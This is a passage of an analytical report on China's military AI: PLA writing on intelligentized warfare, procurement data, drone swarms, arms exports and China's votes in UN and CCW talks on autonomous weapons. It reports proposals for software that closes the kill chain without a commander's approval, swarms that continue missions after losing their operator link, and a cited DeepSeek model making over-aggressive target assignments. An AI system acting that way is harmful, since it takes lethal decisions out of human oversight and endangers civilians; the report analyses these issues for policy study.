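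### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers describe modernisation in three steps. "Mechanization" gives the armed forces enough modern weapons, "informatization" connects those weapons and collects their data, and "intelligentization" applies AI to the data so that commanders and machines can act faster. In 2020, Xi combined the terms with the goal of a world-class military by the middle of the century. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American survey of 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020, found that most early writers never defined intelligent warfare and described it only as a more advanced stage of war based on AI and autonomy.

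Recent writing is more concrete. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the think tank RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties, published between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles' main subject was the kill chain, the steps between finding a target and striking it. For example, a radar crew might detect a ship, an analyst identify it, a staff officer choose a missile battery and a commander approve the strike, while the ship keeps moving. PLA researchers are trying to automate parts of every step. They publish on recognising enemy radars, tracking ships, planning fire, and telling whether an approaching drone is a scout, an attacker or a decoy.

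Two authors from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the Taiwan Strait, proposed a system for assigning strikes that resembles a taxi app. Commanders would issue a list of targets in real time instead of assigning weapons in advance. Software would then compare the available launchers, assign the strikes and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain". In the passage that Wang and colleagues translate, the two authors do not mention a commander's approval.

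The RAND team found reports that units in several regions use AI to manage warehouses and supplies. It found only concepts, and no published case of use, for faster combat decisions and cooperation among drones. It also found that PLA authors wrote little about escalation or about losing control of AI. China's 2021 position paper asks all states to avoid miscalculation and escalation, so one would expect its officers to study how AI might cause them, though they may do so in classified work.

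### Firms, universities and the PLA's orders

Under its policy of military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi made a priority, China encourages civilian companies and universities to compete for defence work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 announcing the winner of an AI-related contract. They found that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract.

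CSET then examined the 338 organizations that won two or more contracts. About 72% were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. Together, the companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The state-owned companies won much larger contracts, averaging about $747,000 against $170,000 for those reporting no state ownership. CETC, a state-owned electronics group, won 90 contracts, and seven universities with long-standing defence ties won a total of 114. One of the seven, Harbin Engineering University, won a contract for software that reassigns tasks within a swarm of underwater drones.

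The dataset contains no classified contracts, and the 2,090 notices with a stated price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The dataset counts a company as private if it does not describe itself as state-owned, and some of these companies probably have informal ties to the state. The notices therefore show which companies compete for this work, but not what share of the PLA's AI these companies supply.

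In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied an earlier stage, when the PLA asks for bids. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, had a language model translate them, and read a large subset by hand. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. None was for a major weapon system, and the requests do not show whether the products worked. Counts like these also depend heavily on the definition of AI. For *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), the commercial data company Datenna searched 850,000 procurement records going back to 2020 for Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligence", and flagged only 1,617 tenders.

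The PLA also buys tools built on commercial language models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that asked for tools based on DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. Private firms won most of the contracts. Reuters said it could not verify all of the tenders in a report that NDTV carried as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles.

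Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for Nvidia and AMD chips, which makes it harder for Beijing to argue that foreign export controls hurt peaceful users. The United States cannot cleanly separate military from civilian AI either, since its armed forces also buy from commercial AI companies.

### What China has shown

Most public information about the weapons comes from the state broadcaster CCTV or the manufacturers. The table below draws on the RAND study, The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's account of a CCTV programme, *200 طائرة في شبكة واحدة… الصين تفتح باب "الحرب الآلية"*. The claims about the Atlas system's maker come from Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. The figures for decision-support software come second-hand from a Russian article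 on VPK.name and are the least reliable.

| System | What China has shown or claimed | What outsiders can only infer |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 jet drone | Flies in formation with the crewed J-20 fighter | Whether the fighter's crew would choose its targets |
| Swarm 1 and Swarm 2, launched from trucks | 48 drones per truck; one operator for more than 200; drones divide tasks and carry on when jamming cuts their link | Whether armed drones would also attack without the link |
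| Atlas swarm system | Truck-launched drones; CETC claims Chinese swarms can handle reconnaissance, strike and damage assessment | Whether a person approves the strike |
| Jiutian, a large drone that releases smaller ones | First flight in December 2025 | How much the smaller drones would decide for themselves |
| Armed "robot wolves" | Shown in the September 2025 parade; the maker wants to link them with aerial swarms | Any ability to select targets |
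| "Digital chief of staff", software from the National University of Defense Technology | In simulated landings, commanders decided 43% faster with its help | Whether battalions already use it, as the Russian article reports |

The swarms have the best-documented autonomy. Each drone runs its own software and coordinates routes and roles with the others, so the operator gives general orders instead of flying individual aircraft. Because CETC sells swarms, the weaknesses it admits are more credible than its claims of mastery. It says that swarms of mixed types still struggle under heavy jamming, that small targets are hard to detect against a cluttered background, and that coordination between air, ground and sea systems is incomplete.

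### Is the PLA seeking an absolute advantage?

Some Chinese officers want a large military lead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that AI could create "a new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. Neither was setting policy, but both statements would be awkward for Chinese diplomats to explain when they ask other states to forgo absolute military advantage.

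The procurement requests target particular American strengths. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for ways to detect submarines by sound, and others for algorithms that calculate satellites' orbits or analyze their shape and orientation. The submarine requests matter most, because a state that could reliably find its rival's missile submarines would come close to being able to disarm it. The requests don't specify which submarines the PLA wants to find, but it probably cares more about the attack submarines that would defend Taiwan, since American missile submarines can hide across whole oceans.

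No public evidence suggests that China has such a lead or is close to one. Its requests were mostly for prototypes, and it still trails the United States in the most advanced AI models. An army that is catching up can write about overtaking its rival without breaching a rule against absolute advantage. Secret programmes could make this judgement wrong, particularly in undersea detection, where a breakthrough would be more useful if nobody knew about it. A more basic problem is that the rule is vague, so even full access to the PLA's research would not show how large a lead China thinks the rule allows.

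### Who decides in a PLA operation?

PLA writers often endorse human control. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper. Articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles mentioning AI rose proportionally less, from 967 to 2,513. Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases, so the figures measure how often writers express this position, not how carefully they argue for it. Because everything in the newspaper has official approval, the articles are good evidence of the PLA's position but poor evidence of officers' private views.

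The usual argument for human control is that software cannot be held responsible for a war, but other arguments concern AI's ability. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that a *PLA Daily* article on New Year's Eve 2024 said AI could help with analysis and planning but could not replace human autonomy and creativity. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) notes that Wang Ronghui, a scholar formerly at a PLA engineering academy, likewise argues that victory depends on human initiative.

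Other writers give people a much smaller role. In October 2024, the Journal reports, a group of theorists predicted that algorithms would drive future wars and that swarms would be the main way of fighting. Major General Zeng Haiqing has written of "instant kills" and of low-cost unmanned vehicles whose software assigns each one its task. The two views are compatible if people command the campaign while machines fight the individual engagements. But the 2021 position paper also asks states to try to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time, and many engagements would end before anyone could do so.

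In November 2026, writers in the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, said that drone warfare moved too fast for China's chain of command and cited Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let frontline officers make more decisions themselves.

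If the Party will not trust junior officers, it may prefer software that headquarters controls. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values decision-support systems partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. The PLA calls this problem the "five incapables", which include officers who cannot assess a situation, make operational decisions or handle surprises. Software may well improve such officers' decisions, but those who need it for this reason are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. The PLA could then keep a human in command, as its newspaper insists, but that person would have little real control.

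Xi's purges make this worse. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim argues that frightened officers report what their superiors want to hear, and that software trained on readiness and logistics reports would learn from the falsehoods. *PLA Daily* writers have discussed data quality for AI in some 340 articles and written about faked reports in many others, but Lim found no article that linked the purges to the quality of military data. Targeting programs that rely on radar or cameras are much less exposed to this problem.

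There is also evidence of caution. Probasco and colleagues found that the targeting requests mostly concerned finding, locating and tracking targets. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at a PLA artillery academy who warned that one DeepSeek model sometimes made "over-aggressive target assignments". They also cite others who feared that opaque reasoning would erode human oversight.

The swarm tests are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the principle. CCTV presented the drones' ability to continue their missions after jamming cut the link to their operator as a strength. If armed drones attacked without that link, nobody could suspend them, contrary to what China has asked of all states. But the missions CCTV described included reconnaissance, and drones that navigate alone may still need permission to fire. Swarm 2 can carry munitions, so whether it could attack without a link matters in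 practice. China could settle much of this by publishing whether its armed drones must return, crash harmlessly or continue the attack when they lose contact.

### Selling armed drones

In its 2021 position paper, China also asks states to limit the proliferation of military AI. It has had rules on missile exports since 2002 and joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. Since September 2024 it has prohibited exports of civilian drones that the exporter knows are for military use. In October 2026 it proposed a list of AI technologies that would cover agents designed for defence.

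China has been less restrictive in exporting armed drones. According to SIPRI's data, it delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade to early 2023, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. China's customers included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Pakistan. UN investigators concluded that the Emirates operated Chinese Wing Loong II drones in Libya despite a UN arms embargo. The BBC traced a strike that killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli in January 2020 to one of these drones. The Emirates bore the main responsibility for the breach, but such misuse is a foreseeable result of selling armed drones widely.

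Crews fly the Wing Loong II by remote control and choose its targets, so these sales are better evidence of China's attitude to armed drones than to AI. There is less evidence about autonomy. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as fully autonomous, even for lethal strikes. Such advertising does not prove that the drones can carry out strikes autonomously, or that any customer has used them that way.

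The most serious recent case involves Russia. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies that it accused of helping develop and build the Garpiya, a long-range attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine. Beijing replied that it controls drone exports strictly and does not arm either side. Outsiders cannot see the contracts, the software supplied with the aircraft or later updates. They do not know whether Chinese officials approved the work, failed to notice it or chose not to ask.

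China has been willing to sell armed aircraft to governments that the United States had turned down, which is hard to reconcile with China's call for restraint. The evidence does not show that it has exported an autonomous weapon. The United States has since loosened its own limits on large drone exports, in 2020 and again in September 2025, when it decided to review them much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft.

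### China's defence and America's conduct

Chinese officials say that their posture is defensive and that others lead the military AI race. They point to China's policy of striking only after being attacked and its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. PLA commentators focus on the United States. In 2025 an official PLA social media account accused Google of risking "immeasurable" harm by loosening its limits on military AI. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted a rise in PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI that spring.

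Shi Haiming and two colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology make this argument most fully, in an article that Wang and colleagues cite. They warn that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country" to intervene abroad, presumably because that country would risk fewer of its own soldiers. This is a good point, and it applies equally to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In the same article, they predict that clusters of unmanned systems will become the "main actors" in war.

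China's equipment alone does not show whether its posture is defensive. Sensors that track ships off its coast would help it repel an American fleet, but would also help it blockade or invade Taiwan. China has not fought a war since 1979, which supports its claim to a defensive posture, though it has also had fewer opportunities to test its weapons and its restraint.

The claim that others lead in using AI in combat is largely right, as American targeting in the war with Iran showed. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending limit on its main contract for the Maven targeting platform to about $1.3 billion through 2029. That is more than twice the value of all the priced notices that McFaul and colleagues collected, although Chinese secrecy makes the comparison rough. China is well ahead in manufacturing. The Journal reports that its factories can make a million or more cheap, capable drones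 a year, while American production is in the tens of thousands.

The United States has responded with its own push for scale. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would build autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command does not exist yet, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* gives a target date of 1 October 2027. Until then, Project Agincourt will pair military operators with entrepreneurs to develop prototypes quickly. The Air Force and Navy are also developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters, as the GJ-11 does with the J-20.

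Hegseth also set up a study of future warfare to identify the domains "that we must conquer" (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). This is close to the pursuit of absolute advantage that China condemns. Because the United States has never promised to give up such an advantage, China can call the policy dangerous but not inconsistent. The two countries look more alike on human control. Both say that people remain responsible while buying software that leaves those people less time to think.

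Outsiders know far more about American military failures, such as the strike on the school in Minab, and new American military organisations than about their Chinese counterparts. Congress must still approve Hegseth's command and could reject or reshape it in public, whereas the Chinese public learned of the PLA's Information Support Force at its founding ceremony in April 2024, when Xi broke up the Strategic Support Force and created the new force to run the PLA's networks.

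## China's votes and negotiating conduct

China's votes and signatures are public, whereas the PLA can keep its software secret. Between February 2023 and November 2026, governments settled eleven main texts on military AI in New York, in Geneva and at the REAIM summits, and China had to take a position on each. It voted against none, and those it clearly supported committed it to little more than further talks.

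| Date | Forum | Text | China | United States | Russia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM, The Hague | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 states |
| Dec 2023 | General Assembly | Autonomous weapons | Abstained | For | Against | 152–4–11 |
| Sept 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 of 100 |
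| Dec 2024 | General Assembly | Autonomous weapons | Abstained | For | Against | 166–3–15 |
| Dec 2024 | General Assembly | AI in the military domain | For | For | Against | 159–2–5 |
| Dec 2025 | General Assembly | Autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against | Against | 164–6–7 |
| Dec 2025 | General Assembly | AI in the military domain | For | Against | Against | 167–5–5 |
| Dec 2025 | General Assembly | AI in nuclear command | Did not vote against | Against | Against | 118–9–44 |
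| Feb 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | Joint declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 of 85 |
| Oct 2026 | First Committee | Autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against | Against | 163–5–9 |
| Nov 2026 | CCW Review Conference | Two-year mandate | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | No vote |

Vote totals are the numbers of states in favour, against and abstaining. They are for the full Assembly, except the October 2026 total, which is for the First Committee. Committee and Assembly totals can differ because some delegations miss one of the votes. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the number of votes in favour in the committee that year, which rose to 164 in the Assembly.

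China has abstained on every resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States supported the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but opposed them after that, so China is now closer to the majority than the United States is.

### Three summits

China endorsed the first REAIM text, the 2023 Call to Action, a short appeal for responsible use and more dialogue. In the more detailed Blueprint for Action, issued in Seoul in September 2024, governments said that military staff should be able to understand, explain and trace what AI systems produce, encouraged legal reviews, and gave particular attention to decision-support systems (REAIM, 2024). About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the Blueprint, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

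The hosts had tried to meet some of the concerns China usually raises. The Blueprint protects fair access to non-military AI, recognises that states have different security needs, and calls for assistance to developing countries. But it does not mention hegemony or absolute military advantage, and it lists UN meetings as only one of several kinds of forum.

The Blueprint also calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not mention informing that decision. The sequence suggests that China objected in Seoul partly because of the Blueprint's broader wording, though it may have objected only because a group of hosts had drafted the text.

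In A Coruña in February 2026, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, presented his government's position but did not sign the declaration. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the ministry's summary, he asked all countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to keep weapons under human control. He also repeated China's pledge not to engage in an AI arms race and said that it would keep its policy transparent. The State Council had not mentioned absolute advantage in its subsection on military AI three months earlier, but the speech shows that China still makes the demand.

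The ministry's summary does not explain why China declined to sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, wrote that "responsible use" was too vague, that the declaration could entrench Western technological dominance, and that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. Geopolitechs also reports these reasons.

Jin is not an official, so these reasons show at most how Beijing might like others to understand its refusal. The complaint about vagueness is weak, since China asks every country to be "prudent and responsible", which is also vague. The last reason is more believable, but it fits awkwardly with Li's speech, because a state that wants room to catch up is asking for restraint mainly from those ahead of it.

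Israel and Russia also refused to sign the declaration, according to CIGI, and Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* notes that the United States had signed the earlier summit texts. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. Jin made the same comparison, arguing that Beijing and Washington both feared a rival would sign and then cheat. That fear is reasonable for a treaty that limits weapons, but it is a poor reason to refuse a declaration that doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

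### The resolutions in New York

Austria has led the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged two days of consultations in New York. Support grew from 152 states in 2023 to 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

China's statements suggest that it abstains because it wants the subject to stay in the CCW, which fits its 2024 abstention well but not its 2025 one. In 2024, consultations in New York gave the subject a second forum. In 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots, the Assembly dropped the consultations and called on the CCW's parties to complete the draft elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". That request was close to China's own. In a working paper submitted in the same month as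 the committee vote, China also wanted the expert group to make "substantive progress as soon as possible".

The difference probably lies in the goal of that progress, since the 2025 resolution also noted the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. China has never accepted prohibitions beyond its narrow category of "unacceptable" weapons, and a vote in favour would have made it harder for China to insist on that limit later.

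The October 2026 resolution went further and called for negotiations. The AFP report *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, published in The Straits Times, lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among the nine abstentions. In it, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls China's stance a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

China is willing to vote in a small minority, so reluctance to stand alone does not explain its abstentions. In December 2025 it voted with North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Russia against a resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, which passed by 147 votes to 5 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China could have voted against the Austrian resolutions, as Russia did, if it had wanted to stop them.

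#### AI in the military domain

China has supported the broader resolutions on military AI, which the Netherlands has helped to lead. In the 2025 resolution, the General Assembly arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. The UN's press release lists the states that opposed the resolution or abstained, and China is not among them.

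The exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Shen Jian spoke for China. Voting for the exchanges was easy for Beijing because they included every UN member, covered all military AI, and could not produce a rule.

UN meetings also help China get its language into UN documents. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI summarises governments' views, including the idea that states should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or pursue hegemony. The report does not name the governments behind each view, but this is China's language. A host of a REAIM summit could leave it out of a declaration, whereas the UN had to summarise what every government sent in. The report also records that some governments reject the idea of "responsible" use because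 states have not agreed on its meaning, and that at least one wants any UN process to work by consensus.

The Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process on military AI. The General Assembly agreed only to three days of talks, which the United States opposed.

#### AI in nuclear command

The 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons is the most revealing of the three because the Assembly demanded human control over both the final decision and the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that use AI. Nine states voted against it, among them the United States, Russia, France and Britain.

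China was therefore the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not oppose the resolution. The UN's press release does not name the 44 states that abstained, so it does not show whether China voted in favour or abstained. A vote in favour would have taken China beyond the Lima statement, whereas an abstention would have left its position roughly unchanged. Either way, China had less to lose than the other permanent members if its forces rely less on automated warning, but too little is public about its command system to tell whether they do.

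### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with the parties divided over whether to start negotiations. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The United States wanted five years to discuss voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

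The conference could not begin on time because Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and there was no agenda without its agreement. The president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, halted the meeting before noon and was still looking for a solution six hours later. At a preparatory meeting on 7 September, Russia's delegate had complained about outsiders who made political accusations and had accepted the rules of procedure for that meeting only. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine.

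Once the talks started, the proposed mandate became weaker almost every time it came back to the screen. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the changes:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
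3. On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law and add new rules "where appropriate".
4. That night, the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

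Russia reportedly objected to the last two phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of what he describes happened behind closed doors. He blames both the United States and Russia. According to Antena 3, which cites the Guardian, diplomats said the Americans had looked for a way to reach consensus, while Russia had not acted in good faith. The American delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it hesitated over a binding treaty.

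The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than it seems. In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. That mandate named a convention as the goal, however, while the Geneva mandate names only "an instrument", whose legal status the expert group will recommend at the end. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. This is correct, but any one of the 128 parties can block such an instrument.

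### What China wanted in Geneva

China has for years spoken in favour of new law in general terms. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed it among 40 countries calling for a treaty, with the note "on use only", referring to its 2018 position. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate forum and said it was "necessary to negotiate". Two years later, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

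China was more guarded in the two months before the conference. On 7 September 2026, its delegate supported "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a machine-made transcript. The next day the delegate asked for a mandate that all parties could accept. Neither statement mentioned a protocol or a negotiating mandate, and extending the old mandate would have satisfied China's wording. Over the same two days, Sri Lanka, New Zealand, Austria and South Africa all asked for negotiations, and France said it could support them.

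The evidence that China was ready for a protocol in November comes from a press report that Antena 3 relayed. The report's phrase, "support or readiness", also applies to European and NATO states in general, though according to the same report, France, Germany and Britain resisted a binding law. If those three count as ready for a protocol, China's inclusion in the group is weak evidence that it pressed for a binding one.

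The accounts of the final night describe China neither as an obstacle nor as a defender of the stronger text. The most likely explanation is that China would have accepted a mandate for a protocol if Russia and the United States had, but made no effort to persuade them.

### Why consensus, and what it costs

China's working paper of November 2025 lists "adhering to consensus-building" among its three proposals for the CCW. Consensus protects China from being outvoted. It can also reasonably be defended on the grounds that the CCW includes the main military powers, and a ban on autonomous weapons that binds only states without them would protect few civilians. In September, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States made similar arguments. So did South Africa, which wants a binding treaty and warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

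Consensus also fits the GSI. The Initiative calls on states to take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously, and a procedure that stops when one country objects is a natural way to make them do so. China has linked the GSI to conventional arms control, though not to the consensus procedure itself. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told the UN that conventional arms control was "one of the key areas" for implementing the Initiative. At the November conference, any single objection was decisive, so Russia did not have to show that its concern was legitimate to prevail over more than 100 states that wanted new law.

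China does not apply the principle everywhere, as WAICO's voting rules showed. In 2019 it voted for the resolution creating the cybercrime committee, and the resolution passed by only 79 votes to 60. The Assembly's 2025 resolution against being the first to place weapons in outer space, which urges work on the Chinese and Russian draft treaty, passed by 123 votes to 52. China did not complain that either majority was too small.

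Insisting on consensus in Geneva has disadvantages for China too. In its working paper and again in September, China asked the Review Conference for a comprehensive review of how states were implementing the convention. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disputes prevented that review. China has also supported a ban on "unacceptable" weapons for eight years without getting one, even though its version would have required very little of the other powers.

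The greater risk is that other states will stop waiting for the CCW and write a treaty outside it. The CCW's parties last restricted a type of weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. Dissatisfied governments then negotiated complete bans outside the convention, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. China joined neither treaty, so their terms do not bind it, but it had little say in them, and both have stigmatized weapons that it keeps.

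#### The majority route inside the convention

Article 8 of the CCW lets parties bypass the expert group without leaving the convention. Any party can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who must then ask the others whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority (at least 65 states) agrees, the Secretary-General convenes one open to every country. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route if the Review Conference failed. By the campaign's count, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft.

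That is only one more than the 65 needed, and the support may not hold. A government that supports negotiations in a speech may hesitate to sign a letter that Washington and Moscow oppose. The 66 also had in mind a stronger draft than the version the group adopted in September. Under Article 8, a conference adopts protocols in the same way as states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore force negotiations to begin, but Russia or China might still claim a veto over the resulting protocol.

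### Three readings of the pattern

#### China wants binding rules

The simplest reading is that China's stated positions are sincere. It has joined all five CCW protocols, including the ban on blinding lasers, which affected one of its own weapons. While states were negotiating that ban in 1995, a Chinese company was marketing the ZM-87, a portable laser that could damage eyesight at long range. China joined the ban in 1998. In September 2026 it also accepted a definition of autonomous weapons much wider than the one it had proposed.

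The votes are hard to reconcile with this reading. A government that wanted a treaty would have risked little by supporting the 2025 resolution, which sent the subject back to China's preferred forum. China did not vote for the resolution and was not among the 30 states that co-sponsored it with Austria. It also left the proposal for negotiations in November to seven smaller states.

#### China relies on others to refuse

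A more cynical reading is that China can safely sound ready for a protocol because Russia and the United States will block it. China benefits from their opposition whatever its motives. Russia took the blame in November, and campaigners directed most of their remaining criticism at Washington.

China's abstentions on autonomous weapons resolutions are easier to explain if it thinks a treaty is possible and worries about what it would contain than if it expects others to block one and wants only the credit for supporting it. In the second case, China would vote for every resolution, since none is binding. By abstaining, it gives up most of that credit. The credit-seeking explanation better fits its conduct on weapons in outer space, where it has promoted its own draft treaty for years despite American opposition.

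#### China wants a ban that spares its own weapons

On the third reading, China would accept binding rules if they prohibited only weapons that meet its five criteria, and hardly any army wants such weapons. This reading best explains China's abstentions, because a government in that position has no reason to vote against talks but will not vote for a mandate that might produce a broad ban. It also explains why China favors consensus, which would let it block such a ban.

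China's conduct in the expert group gives some support to the view that it is protecting its own weapons. SIPRI reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition when most states wanted to delete it. China accepted the wider definition in September, but this was a small concession and counts only slightly against that view. Israel, Russia and the United States also have weapons to protect, so the evidence is not specific to China.

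The third reading is the most convincing, and it leaves room for part of the first, because China may sincerely want the narrow ban it proposes. The second describes an advantage that China enjoys more than a strategy it follows. All three rest largely on public statements, and a record of what the Chinese delegation said in the closed sessions could change the balance. Until 2028, the expert group's work should offer better tests:

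| What might happen | If China wants binding rules in general | If China relies on others to refuse | If China wants only a narrow ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| States request a conference under Article 8 | It supports the request | It objects, citing consensus | It objects unless states first agree on a narrow scope |
| Russia and the United States accept a protocol | It helps to finish the text | It finds new objections | It accepts if the ban keeps its five criteria |
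| A draft bans lethal weapons that nobody can recall | It accepts the ban | It stays silent while others object | It objects, or adds conditions to the ban |
| The expert group discusses legal status | It argues for a binding text | It says that it could accept either | It argues for a binding text with a narrow ban |

The draft ban on weapons that nobody can recall would be the clearest test of China's position. China says that people must be able to suspend every acceptable weapon, so it could not easily object on principle. To oppose the ban, it would have to argue that such a weapon should remain legal as long as it does not kill at random or learn by itself, and its argument would show which of its five criteria it considers essential. Delegations may well argue this in closed session, as they did on the last night in November, so written proposals will be the best evidence. China set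 out its criteria in a 2022 working paper, and a new paper for the expert group would show whether it still thinks a weapon must meet all five to be unacceptable.

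## How other states have responded

China would find it easier to shape rules on military AI if the governments that support the GSI also backed its proposals on weapons. When the foreign ministry published the Concept Paper on 21 February 2023, its spokesman said that over 80 countries and regional organisations had endorsed or supported the Initiative, according to *Paper details way to achieve world peace* (Zhang, 2023). By the end of that October the number had passed 100, according to *Jointly Implementing the Global Security Initiative For Lasting Peace and Security* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), a speech by a Chinese diplomat. China's latest count is more than 130, according to *GSI gains fresh backing as risks grow* (Zhao, 2026).

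### What China counts as support

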